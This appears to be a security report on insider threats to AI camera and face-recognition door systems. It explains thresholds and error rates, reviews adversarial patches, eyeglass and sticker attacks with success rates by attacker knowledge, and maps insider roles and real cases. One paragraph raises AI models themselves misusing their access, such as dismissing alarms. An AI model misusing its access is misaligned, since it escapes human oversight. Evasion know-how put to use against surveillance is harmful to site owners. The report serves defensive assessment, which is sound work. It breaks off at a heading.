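# Insider Threats to AI-Based Physical Surveillance and Access Control Systems

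## How AI surveillance and access control work, and who counts as an insider

AI-based physical surveillance uses machine-learning models to interpret camera footage of a place. The models detect people, track them between camera views, and sometimes identify them. AI-based access control uses similar models to decide who may enter, usually by comparing the face at a door with a photograph on file. Both depend on vision models, which learn from large collections of images and can fail on inputs that a human guard would handle easily. An insider threat is the chance that someone with authorised access to such a system, or with knowledge of it, will deliberately or unintentionally harm the organisation that relies on it.

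### From the camera to the door

Suppose an employee crosses a car park to the staff entrance of a warehouse. A camera captures many images, or frames, of her each second. A person detector, a model that finds human figures in images, marks where people appear in each frame but does not identify them. A tracker then links the marks across frames, so the software treats several hundred detections as one moving person. A further step may attach an identity to that track. A vision-language model, which takes images or video and answers in words, can also do some of this work. Sites that need coverage in the dark often add thermal cameras.

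Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that nobody can reliably judge such a chain one frame at a time. A detector may start a recording or an alert, but the tracker gathers evidence over dozens of frames, so a person the detector misses in one frame may well reappear in the next with her track intact. It can be worse when the detector misses nobody but the track jumps to somebody else, since the log then shows an unbroken but false history. The paper reviews other people's experiments and reports no new measurements, but the point follows from the design of these systems.

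At the entrance, a second camera takes a closer picture of the employee's face. This step can fail before recognition begins. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a study of aircraft boarding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists sunglasses, a face outside the field of view and a quality check that rejects the photograph as ordinary causes. At several airports in June 2019, some cameras did not trigger, and others triggered only after the traveller had stepped away and come back. If the picture is usable, the system compares the face with the stored ones and either releases the lock or leaves it shut.

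A person usually makes the final decision. A guard checks the alarm, or manually admits an employee the system has rejected. At the airports, staff resolved most false rejections by checking documents and looking at the traveller. Grother and colleagues point out that this fallback also offers a way to bypass the software, since an impostor who fails the face match can appeal to the staff and will probably board. A security manager can therefore learn rather little from the matching software's accuracy without also examining what happens to the people it rejects.

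### How a system compares two faces

Face recognition begins with enrolment, which registers a person's face as the reference for later comparisons. A model turns the enrolment photograph into a template, a list of numbers, commonly a few hundred of them. The model is trained to produce similar lists from two pictures of the same person and different lists from pictures of different people. At the door, the same model turns a new picture into a second list, and the system computes a similarity score from the two. One common score treats each list as a direction in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The lock opens if the score exceeds the similarity threshold, which someone has to choose.

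The false accept rate is how often the system admits the wrong person, and the false reject rate is how often it refuses the right one. Test laboratories usually report the narrower false match and false non-match rates, which describe errors in comparing pairs of images at a given threshold, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. These rates exclude cases where the camera fails to take a photograph, even though such failures also keep employees out.

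An invented example shows how raising the match threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more employees. Ten employees and ten strangers try a door whose face recognition system scores matches from 0 to 100. The employees score 96, 94, 93, 91, 90, 88, 84, 81, 76 and 68 against their own templates. The strangers, each using a borrowed badge, score 83, 74, 66, 61, 58, 52, 47, 44, 39 and 30 against the badge owner's template.

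| Threshold | Employees refused | Strangers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| 80 | 2 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 85 | 4 in 10 | 0 in 10 |

No setting brings both columns to zero, because one stranger scored higher than three of the employees. Separating the two groups' scores would require a better model, a better camera or better enrolment photographs.

Real systems do far better than this. Grother and colleagues simulated 567 departing flights of 420 passengers each, with the threshold set so that only about 1 in 3,333 searches by people not on the flight would return a match. With one earlier photograph per traveller, the best algorithm boarded 428 of the flights without a false refusal. With an average of six photographs, it boarded 545, which shows the value of careful enrolment. The algorithms date from 2018 to 2021. NIST runs its face recognition tests continuously and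 lets developers submit a new algorithm as often as every four months, so current performance may differ.

They call the false positive rate the primary security setting of an access control system that searches many faces, and they treat its value as a policy decision for the owner. The owner can set the rate only approximately, by starting from the vendor's recommended threshold and refining it with tests or logs, because the rate at a given threshold varies with image quality and with the age, sex and origin of the people at the door.

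A more serious limitation of the false accept rate is that it normally measures only chance matches, where the model scores two people picked more or less at random as alike. Even a very low rate is almost no evidence that a system can stop someone who is trying to deceive it. Showing a biometric sensor something meant to deceive it, such as a mask or a photograph, is called a presentation attack, and systems need separate software to catch it. With that software in place, an impostor has to get past it and also match an enrolled face. The software also sometimes flags honest users, which adds to the false refusals.

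### What a failure means for security

"Recognition" is a loose word for several tasks that fail in different ways. Detection establishes only that a person or a face is present. If the detector misses someone, the later stages receive no input, so there is no track, comparison or alarm. If it reports someone who isn't there, operators have to clear the false detection, and Dela Cruz and colleagues note that a flood of these can serve an attacker as a distraction.

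One-to-one verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. An employee presents a badge, and the system compares her face with the one template stored for that badge. A false accept lets a thief use a stolen badge, while a false reject delays the employee and leaves a guard to decide what to do.

One-to-many identification doesn't require a badge. The system compares a person's face with a gallery of every enrolled face and opens the door if the highest score exceeds the threshold. A stranger is more likely to match someone in a larger gallery. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *p*, and comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* enrolled people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.04% with 420 people and about 4% with 42,000. The owner can reduce it by setting a stricter threshold,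 but the system will then refuse more of the people it should admit. Grother and colleagues found this effect in their simulations. With the false positive rate held fixed, error rates in galleries of 42,000 were often three times those in galleries of 420, though a few algorithms stayed below 1%.

It also matters whether a system normally finds a match. An office door system does because its regular users are enrolled, but a casino system that checks for compulsive gamblers at the entrance finds no match for most customers. For the casino, a missed match is the security failure, while a false match can seriously harm an innocent person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, tied to face recognition errors. It also describes how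 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted and sometimes banned shoppers after false matches, until regulators barred it from using the technology in its stores for five years. An attacker can evade a watchlist by resembling nobody on it, but must match an enrolled person to open a door.

### Patterns that mislead a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. A physical adversarial example is an object in the scene rather than edited image data, and an adversarial patch is one confined to a single visible area, such as a printed pattern. Unlike a mask, which works by looking like the victim, a patch exploits whatever the model has learned to respond to, so a guard standing next to the camera might see only a bold print.

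In 2016, Sharif and colleagues showed that printed eyeglass frames could make face recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. NIST (2025) names this work as one of the first physical cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Eykholt and colleagues later misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Object detectors were harder to fool because the pattern has to mislead the model across many candidate boxes of different sizes and still work when distance, angle and light change. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues applied the idea to surveillance, using a printed patch that hid the person carrying it from a widely used person detector.

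The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports a result by Liu and colleagues in which a patch cut a detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of how completely and correctly it finds objects, from 65.70% to 0.02%. The conditions were highly favorable to the attacker, because the patch was part of the image data and the team had trained it on the same kind of detector it was meant to defeat.

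Outside the laboratory, attackers have mostly used cruder methods. NIST cites a US identity-verification service that found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of others. In a later fraud case, the suspect wore wigs. These people were claiming unemployment benefits remotely, so the comparison with physical access control is limited. Still, it suggests that an attacker who can use a simple trick will not bother with a computed pattern.

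How much the attacker knows about the model is the other half of the matter, and researchers sort it into levels:

- **Full knowledge (white-box):** the attacker knows the model's architecture, meaning its internal layout, and its trained parameters, the numbers it acquired in training.
- **Partial knowledge (grey-box):** the attacker knows some of these things, for example the architecture or the training data.
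- **No knowledge (black-box):** the attacker knows nothing of the model's internals, though they may be able to submit images and see what comes back.

An attacker who does not know the model can sometimes still fool it, because an adversarial example made against one model may also mislead another. Several studies that NIST cites attribute this effect, called transfer, to similarities in where models separate categories. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. That ranking is sensible for outsiders, but a person who administers the model may have the knowledge needed for a white-box attack as part of the job.

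### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, including its buildings, equipment, networks and information. CISA's examples include vendors, custodians, repair staff and the people who develop the organisation's products. Because the definition covers past access, a contractor who installed the cameras three years ago and has since changed employer is still an insider.

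That wording does not require bad intent. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, their legitimate access. It dropped that condition in May 2023, so the term now describes only a person's position. NPSA explained that people with legitimate access also cause harm unintentionally, and that the old wording confused everyone on the inside with the few who become a threat.

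How to respond to a case still depends heavily on the insider's intent. *Secure your team*, guidance from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), has the most detailed classification, dividing insiders into deliberate, influenced and unwitting.

A malicious insider knowingly causes harm. Some join an organisation honestly and become malicious later, while others join to exploit the access. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for nuclear sites, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, distinguishes active insiders, who might open a door or ignore an alarm, from passive ones, who only pass on information. For adversarial patches, passive insiders deserve more attention than they might seem to, because they can tell an outsider which detector a site runs without going near a camera.

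A coerced insider acts out of fear, because of blackmail or a threat to their family. NZSIS puts people who take bribes in the same "influenced" group, while CISA counts harm done for personal benefit as intentional. CISA's distinction is probably more useful to defenders, because a frightened employee may welcome a safe way to report the pressure, but a bribed one has good reason to keep quiet.

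A careless insider does not intend harm. Examples in the New Zealand guidance include letting in a visitor who has a fake pass, thinking a door is locked when the bolt has not engaged, and sending sensitive documents to a private email account to finish work at home. According to the guidance, such acts are more common than deliberate ones.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens. NZSIS's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026) reports deliberate, influenced and unwitting acts within the previous twelve months, but its case studies concern misused computer access and approaches by foreign states, not cameras or doors. CREST, a British security research centre, warns against counting known cases because the count mostly reflects how good an organisation is at finding them. Official advice is only starting to consider insider threats and AI together. Infosecurity Magazine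 reported that CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide added material on access control and on AI as a tool of deception, but the magazine mentioned no wider assessment of AI's role in insider incidents.

According to the IAEA guide, an insider's advantage comes from access, authority and knowledge, any one of which may be enough. Together they let a person pick the weakest target and the best moment, or spread an act over months so that no single step stands out. The guide is about nuclear material, but these advantages apply whatever is being protected. Even without them, an outsider can wear a mask, borrow a badge, or carry a pattern made to fool a different model and hope that it works on this one too.

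## Mapping what each insider knows and can change

A threat model describes the ways a system could fail, the people who could cause each failure, and what they would need to do so. For AI-based cameras and doors, the assessor has to find out what each person knows about the AI model and the site, and what each person can change. Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the site often belong to different people. An engineer at the vendor may know every parameter of the person detector but not where the cameras are installed, while a night guard knows the cameras' blind spots but has probably never heard the model's name.

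### Building the threat model

Suppose the owner of a warehouse with car park cameras and a face recognition door commissions an assessment. The assessor starts with the failures that would hurt the business, such as an intruder crossing the car park undetected, a stranger getting through the staff entrance, or false alarms becoming so frequent that the guards stop responding. She then lists the parts of the system that could cause each failure.

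An ordinary IT inventory is too coarse for this purpose, because it lists a server and its software but treats all the files on it as equally important. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* that someone who alters a model's training data can influence its later decisions, so the damage reaches well beyond the machine that stored the file. Their inventory of a typical machine-learning system has 15 components, including the data store, the labelling process, the training software and the repository of finished models. A warehouse that buys a finished product has only a few of these on its premises. The vendor has the rest, so the assessment has to cover the vendor's staff too. The assessor also has to add the parts specific to cameras and doors: the enrolment photographs, the similarity threshold,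 the camera positions and the procedure for handling alarms.

Next she lists the people who know about each part or can reach it. No single department can do this, because physical security staff know who holds keys, the IT department knows who has an administrator account, and human resources knows who left last year. In January 2026, CISA issued guidance on assembling a team from several departments, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. Its main insider threat guide also recommends including legal and privacy staff, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). The vendor will have to answer questions about the model.

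The assessor records each person's knowledge and access separately. Bitton and colleagues do this for attackers on machine-learning systems in general, with nine levels of knowledge and eleven kinds of access. The levels of knowledge run from a general idea of the model's task to complete knowledge of its training data, algorithm and parameters. One kind of access is the ability to manipulate an object in a camera's view, which anyone who can walk past the camera has. Carrying an adversarial patch therefore requires no privileges, so an insider's advantage in using one comes mostly from knowledge.

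### The main roles

The table below applies this distinction to a site that buys its software from a vendor. The row for former employees shows how long their knowledge stays accurate, assuming they gained it in their old job.

| Role | Architecture | Parameters | Training data | Threshold | Camera coverage | Alarm handling | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommended value | Rarely | Rarely | Training data, parameters, software updates |
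| Installer | Sometimes | No | No | Value at handover | Yes | Partly | Camera positions, first settings, first accounts |
| System administrator | Often | If the model file is on site | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Threshold, enrolment, accounts, software version, often logs |
| Guard | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Response to alarms, manual admission |
| Enrolled employee | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Own appearance, sometimes own enrolment photograph |
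| Contractor | Depends on the job | Rarely | Rarely | Depends on the job | Where they work | Partly | Equipment they service |
| Former employee | Until the model changes | Until retraining | Until retraining on new data | Until a reset | Until cameras move | Until procedures change | Nothing, if the employer removed all access |

These are typical entries, and the assessor should check them against permission records and interviews. At a small company, the person who installed the cameras may also administer them and watch the screens.

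The system administrator can change more than any other insider, and none of these changes requires an adversarial example. For instance, lowering the similarity threshold lets in more strangers but also refuses fewer employees, so employees might well welcome the change even if the administrator made it for a bad reason. An administrator could just as easily enroll an accomplice's face under a real employee's name, and the recognition model would then admit the accomplice by correctly matching the face to the enrolled record.

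Model developers, by contrast, know the most about the model but little about any one customer, and their changes can reach every site that installs the next update. Full knowledge of the model could also leak from a joint project. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf name an insider at a partner organisation as one possible route. They regard this as a worst case and generally unlikely for military systems, which have several layers of security. Commercial camera systems may have fewer layers.

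The gap between a developer's knowledge and an installer's can be smaller than it looks. Bitton and colleagues count an attacker as knowing the exact model if the system uses a public one and the attacker knows which. An installer who mentions the name of a public model in effect discloses its parameters, because anyone can download them. If the vendor has retrained the model on its own images, the name reveals less, and an attacker would have to rely on attacks developed on the public version also working on the retrained one. The assessor should therefore ask the vendor whether the model is public, and whether the vendor has modified it, before deciding how sensitive its name is.

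Guards usually know nothing about the model, but they decide what happens after it produces a result. A guard who ignores an alarm defeats the detector, the tracker and the alarm software at once. Enrolled employees have much less power, but each time they arrive they learn whether the system accepts them. Bitton and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the model's decision from one who also sees its confidence scores, which are more informative. An employee at the door normally sees only the decision. An administrator may also see the scores, as may a contractor who has opened the diagnostic screen to repair a reader.

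For former employees, the right-hand column can be empty while the others remain full, because their employer can cancel their badge on the last day but they still remember what they learned. Some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly. In the production systems that Bitton and colleagues describe, operators retrain models frequently on fresh data, so a copy of the old parameters gradually becomes a copy of a related model rather than the one in use. Knowledge of camera positions can last longer, since the cameras may stay in the same place for a decade.

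Insiders can also pool what they know. Seven roles give 21 possible pairs, too many to examine in equal detail, so it makes sense to start with pairs whose members fill each other's gaps, such as a developer who knows the model and a guard who knows the site. The guard need not do anything to the system and may not understand why someone wants the information.

The table covers only people. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations using AI models in high-stakes settings should treat the models as insider risks, because they have authorised access and could misuse it. This is a separate problem from a person exploiting a camera system, but if a site lets a vision-language model dismiss alarms without review, the assessor should at least record that permission beside the guard's.

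Once the table is complete, the assessor has to decide which entries to act on. In *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define insider risk as the likelihood and impact of an insider threat being carried out. They assume that no organisation has the resources to prevent every threat, so they recommend ranking threats by risk in a register. For the warehouse, an administrator who quietly lowers the threshold would probably rank above a developer who helps a stranger past the car park cameras, because the change takes a minute and affects every later visitor, while the developer would need a reason to care about this warehouse.

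### What the insider threat frameworks require

The current, seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends 22 practices. Several apply directly to what insiders can change, including controls on privileged users, separation of duties and control of system changes. Others cover trusted outside parties, the removal of data and staff departures. A practice on learning from past incidents is new in this edition.

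AI models do not appear in any of the 22 practice titles or in the seven main threat scenarios that Gardner and colleagues draw from their case records. Their history of the institute's work does include machine learning, as a way of detecting insiders. The existing scenarios still fit some of the relevant cases. A developer who copies a parameter file to sell it commits theft of intellectual property, and an administrator who replaces a working model with a corrupted one commits IT sabotage. A guard who tells a friend which detector the site runs is harder to classify, because he has copied no file and altered no setting, and the information may have been printed on the box.

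CISA published the current edition of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026, the first revision since 2020. The guide covers how to set up an insider threat programme, recognise concerning behaviour and manage departures. Security Today reports that, for involuntary departures, CISA recommends removing physical and remote access based on risk, recovering equipment and allowing no unescorted visits afterwards. These steps remove a former employee's ability to change the system but not their knowledge of it.

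Published accounts disagree about whether the new edition covers attacks on AI models. Security Today describes a warning that insiders with privileged access could alter a model's parameters or poison its training data, meaning corrupt the data so that the model learns something wrong. Infosecurity Magazine and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) both describe the AI material as limited to deception. Infosecurity Magazine attributes this description to CISA, so it may come from the agency's announcement and not from the guide. Security Today's account is more specific and probably reflects the guide's contents better, but both attacks it describes involve changing the model. None of the three accounts mentions an insider who learns how a model works and exploits that knowledge without changing the model.

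The US national minimum standards have a narrower purpose. The White House issued them in November 2012, after large leaks from government networks, for federal departments and agencies that handle classified information. Each agency must appoint a senior official, combine information from its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices, monitor activity on classified networks, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The standards do not mention AI models, and they are a poor fit for a camera system at a private site because network monitoring would not record a guard's conversation with an accomplice or a patterned shirt in the car park.

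Of the four frameworks, the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance is closest to the roles table because it starts with what each position allows a person to do. It tells operators of nuclear sites to examine each position's access, authority and knowledge, and to identify the material and equipment an insider might target. They should then combine measures that prevent an insider from acting with measures that detect, delay and respond to an act already under way. One such measure is the two-person rule, under which nobody enters a sensitive area or performs a sensitive task alone. The 2020 edition has no category for knowledge of an AI model, but an assessor can add one without changing the method.

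### How the taxonomies of machine-learning attacks fit in

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning start from the model. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. For models that classify or detect, it covers three main kinds: evasion, which alters the inputs to a trained model, for example with an adversarial patch; poisoning, which corrupts the model or its training; and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data. The attacker's capabilities include control over training data, the model, its source code or its inputs, and the ability to query the model.

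These capabilities correspond fairly well to jobs. A developer may control the training data and the source code, an administrator who can replace the model file controls the model, and an enrolled employee controls only an input. The taxonomy does not classify attackers by employment, so someone has to match jobs to capabilities at each site. This is worth doing because it often rules out threats. Poisoning, for instance, generally requires write access to the training data. Nobody at a warehouse that never trains a model has that access, so poisoning is a question for the vendor.

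MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, describes attacks in stages, from reconnaissance, through acquiring resources and access, to the effects on the victim. It also collects case studies, including a red-team exercise against a face identification system. One of its techniques, which MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures* reproduces, covers adversarial patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and tools such as laser pointers that disrupt a sensor. The definition helps an assessor because it groups computed patterns with much cruder methods that may cause the same failure.

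D3FEND is MITRE's catalogue of defences. It links them to attacks through the digital objects that both involve, such as files or network traffic. It offers no defences against physical countermeasures because it does not yet list any digital objects for them. The gap is understandable, since a printed shirt leaves nothing on the network to inspect, but a security team working only from D3FEND could overlook the threat.

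An insider can also skip some of the stages in ATLAS. An outsider has to find out what software the site runs, get an account or another way in, and learn something about the model. An administrator has already done all of this as ordinary work before deciding to cause harm, so controls that look for suspicious reconnaissance or stolen passwords will find little.

The insider threat frameworks treat knowledge mainly as information that someone might steal or disclose. The machine-learning taxonomies treat it as a factor that determines which attacks are possible, and they divide it into levels. An assessor needs these levels because a leaked floor plan and a leaked parameter file are both sensitive information but help an attacker in different ways.

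The machine-learning taxonomies omit most of the human side of insider threats, such as a blackmailed employee or a manager who can order a guard to open a door. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the manager's advantage "authority", and making the model more robust does not reduce it. The taxonomies also barely cover an administrator who lowers the similarity threshold or enrols the wrong face, because neither act is an attack on the model. The insider threat frameworks would class both as unauthorised changes to a system, but they don't explain how to recognise a dangerous threshold. An assessor who uses only one of these approaches is likely to miss such cases, so the threat model needs separate entries for enrolment and settings.

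### Documented cases

Insiders have defeated cameras and access controls many times, and the public cases mostly involve simple methods. In 1997, robbers took $18.9 million from the Los Angeles depot of Dunbar Armored, a cash transport company. Their leader, a safety inspector Dunbar had dismissed the day before, had studied the depot while he worked there, knew how to avoid its cameras, and still had working keys to the building. In the table's terms, he had a former employee's knowledge of camera coverage, but his keys gave him a current employee's access.

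The 2006 robbery of a Securitas cash depot in Kent, England, involved two different kinds of insider. One man took a job at the depot and filmed its interior with a hidden camera, which showed the gang the depot's layout and routines. The gang then abducted the depot's manager and his family, forced him to help them get inside, and stole about £53 million. The first man was what the International Atomic Energy Agency would call a passive insider, and the manager was a coerced one. Better detection software would not have stopped either of them, but a procedure that prevented the manager from opening the depot under duress might have helped.

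Insiders have also defeated biometric access systems. In 2013, Brazilian police arrested a doctor at a hospital near São Paulo on suspicion of using silicone fingers to sign in absent colleagues on a fingerprint attendance reader. She was carrying six silicone fingers, and police matched three to co-workers. This was a presentation attack, though on a time clock rather than a locked door. It was unusually easy to prepare because the colleagues whose fingerprints were copied were apparently willing to help.

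In a more recent case, a former technician for the home security company ADT pleaded guilty to computer fraud in Texas in 2021. Over more than four years, he had added his own email address to customers' accounts, which let him watch live video from their homes. He accessed about 200 accounts more than 9,600 times in total. He used the cameras to spy and had no need to evade them, but an installer who can add himself to an account could also use that access to learn a site's camera coverage or alarm settings.

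None of these cases involved an adversarial patch, and neither did any other well-known public case of an insider attack. General statistics on insider incidents are of little help. Security Today cites research that puts the average annual cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million per organisation, and SecureWorld cites a survey in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders within 18 months. Neither figure is broken down to show incidents involving cameras or doors.

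The best case collection, held by the Software Engineering Institute, has a related limitation. It covers over 3,000 insider incidents, but Gardner and colleagues explain that it includes only publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. An attack that uses a working adversarial patch may never be discovered, because a detector that misses a person raises no alarm. Someone who later reviews the recording and sees an intruder in a patterned shirt would naturally conclude that the software made an ordinary mistake.

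The absence of public reports is weak evidence that nobody uses adversarial patches. If *N* incidents have taken place and each has an independent probability *q* of becoming public, the chance that none becomes public is (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is 5%, there is a 36% chance of hearing nothing about 20 incidents, but only a 5% chance of hearing nothing about 60. If *q* is 1%, the chance of hearing nothing about 60 incidents rises to 55%. Nobody has measured *q* for adversarial patches, so the public record cannot show whether nobody uses them or a few people do without being caught.

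The absence of known arrests counts against the idea that insiders already commonly use patches, since frequent use would probably have produced at least a few. In the known cases, people with keys, accounts or cooperative colleagues had easier ways to get what they wanted, which may explain why patches are rare. This explanation is weakest for insiders who know the model well but have no authority at the site, such as developers or former administrators. For them, the threat model has to rely on experiments that measure how much knowledge of a model improves an attack on it.

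## Measuring how much inside knowledge helps an attacker

Some experiments test attacks on the same model while varying how much the attacker knows. The differences in success rate show roughly how much each piece of information helps. They range from almost nothing to more than 90 percentage points, depending on the model, how much of the image the attacker can alter, and the kind of error the attacker needs.

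### Why knowing the model helps

A vision model calculates scores from the pixel values of an image, such as how likely a box is to contain a person. Someone who has the trained parameters can run that calculation and also compute its gradient, which lists how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. If the gradient values are *g*₁, *g*₂, … and the attacker changes the pixel values by small amounts *d*₁, *d*₂, …, the score changes by about *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large effect if they all move the score in the same direction.

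Without the parameters, the attacker cannot compute the gradient of the real model. They can compute it for a substitute model and hope that the resulting attack also works on the real one. They could also estimate the real model's gradient by submitting many images and observing the outputs. According to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), such methods typically need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, which is more than an attacker could make in person at a staff entrance.

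An attacker who has the target model's parameters therefore does not need a substitute model, while one who knows only some details, such as the architecture, can use them to build a better substitute.

### Face recognition at four levels of knowledge

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison for face recognition. It tested five networks, each trained to name 100 people, against attackers trying to make the network give any wrong name. One attacker knew nothing about the network, one had its training data, one knew its architecture and one had full knowledge. The test used one photograph per person, so each percentage point in the results represents one photograph.

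The largest jump in success came from patterned stickers on the face, though the benefit of knowing the architecture depended on the network. Against one network, the stickers succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge or only the training data, 92% when the attacker knew the architecture, and 100% with full knowledge. Against another, knowing the architecture raised success only from 4% to 8%, while full knowledge raised it to 95%.

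Averaging the results over all five networks gives a steadier picture:

| What the attacker altered | No knowledge | Training data | Architecture | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, very slightly | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

For the three wearable patterns, knowing the training data added at most 8 points, while knowing the architecture added about 40 compared with no knowledge. Full knowledge made success almost certain.

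Tong and colleagues tested these patterns by drawing them onto stored photographs, not by having people wear them. They fitted each pattern to the exact photograph it would appear in, but a door camera takes a new picture every time. They point out that a real object faces more constraints than a digital one, so the figures are better read as upper limits. When a single wearable pattern had to work on 20 people's photographs, success with full knowledge fell to between 0% and 91%, depending on the network and the accessory. Even a developer who has every parameter may therefore not be able to make one pattern that works for a whole group of accomplices.

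The labels for the knowledge levels also need to be read with care. The attacker with "no knowledge" had other photographs of the same 100 people, which may be one reason the real training data added so little. Attackers who did not know the architecture used a combination of four other networks, while those who knew it used only one. That probably explains why whole-image changes succeeded more often with no knowledge (87%) than with knowledge of the architecture (81%).

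An attacker who knew the target's architecture may also have had the parameters from which its training started. Tong and colleagues built each of the five networks by further training a publicly available model, and they probably built the substitutes the same way. Some of the 40-point gain could therefore come from shared starting parameters. These probably don't explain the whole gain, because in a separate test whole-image changes transferred 94% of the time between two models with the same architecture but different training data, and only around 50% of the time between models with the same training data but different architectures.

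### Why a simpler test found a smaller advantage

Inside knowledge looks much less valuable in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research institute RAND. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attacked a small classifier that sorted images into ten categories and was right 73% of the time on unaltered images.

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
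|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 points | 18% |
| Training data | 57 points | 16% |
| Architecture | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Everything, including parameters | 65 points | 8% |

The attacker with no inside knowledge did about 85% as much damage as the one with full knowledge. Random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time, so better-informed attackers could lower accuracy only a little further. Having only the training data added 2 points to the damage, and having only the architecture added 3. Having both added 8, presumably because an attacker can then build a close copy of the original model.

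Zhang and colleagues warn that their model was simplistic and recommend similar tests on the models an organisation uses. The attacker's guess about the architecture was also wrong, but fairly close. When the attacker had the training data, the substitute was the same general type of network as the target, with 32 hidden layers instead of 64. The networks in *FACESEC* differed from one another much more.

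The two studies differ most obviously in what the attacker could alter. RAND's attacker slightly changed every pixel, whereas a wearable pattern covers only part of the image. This suggests that whole-image changes transfer well and localised ones transfer poorly, and that inside knowledge therefore matters mainly for localised changes.

*FACESEC* is a good test of that reading because it tried both kinds of change on the same networks and photographs. On average, full knowledge raised the success rate by 22 points for whole-image changes and by between 72 and 95 points for the wearables. What the attacker can alter therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Against one of the five networks, whole-image changes succeeded 40% of the time without knowledge and 94% with it.

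The rule also fails for the type of system normally used on doors. The five networks above were closed-set systems, which can only identify people from the fixed list they were trained on. A company using one would have to retrain it whenever someone joined. Door systems are usually open-set and compare templates, as described earlier, so a company can enrol a new employee from a photograph without retraining.

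Tong and colleagues tested attackers with no inside knowledge on two open-set systems. The wearable patterns succeeded in 13% to 79% of attempts, compared with 1% to 30% on the closed-set versions of the same two networks. Whole-image changes succeeded less often on the open-set versions than on the closed-set ones, with rates of 26% compared with 40% on one network and 55% compared with 83% on the other. On the first network, they became the least successful of the four kinds of change. A security manager should not assume that a localised pattern needs inside knowledge to work.

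*FACESEC* concludes that open-set systems are more vulnerable, but the attacker's effort affects how large the difference looks. These high rates came from attackers who combined several substitute models. With a single substitute, most eyeglass and sticker patterns succeeded only about 20% of the time, according to the paper's appendices. Some of the effect may also be ordinary obstruction. An attack counted as successful if the system no longer matched two photographs of the same person, and anything that covers part of a face can lower the similarity score.

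### Avoiding a match and opening a door

The results so far concern people who avoid a match, which helps them evade a watchlist but doesn't get them through a locked door. The finding about open-set systems is therefore less alarming for access control than it first appears.

*FACESEC* measured impersonation separately and found that inside knowledge helped the attacker greatly. On the closed-set networks, wearable patterns produced the chosen identity in at most 2% of attempts when the attacker had no knowledge or knew only the training data. Knowing the architecture raised this to between 21% and 28% on one network but left it at 5% or less on the other four. With full knowledge, the success rate ranged from 50% to 100%. Wearable patterns also rarely worked against open-set systems when the attacker had to rely on a substitute, succeeding less than 10% of the time in most cases.

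Knowing which face recognition model a door uses is usually not enough to fool it. The greater risk is an insider who can copy the deployed model's parameters, such as a developer, or an administrator if the model file is stored on site. That insider still needs a pattern that works on a real face in front of a real camera, and must get past any presentation attack detection. An administrator could more easily enrol an accomplice.

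### Why average success rates can mislead an attacker

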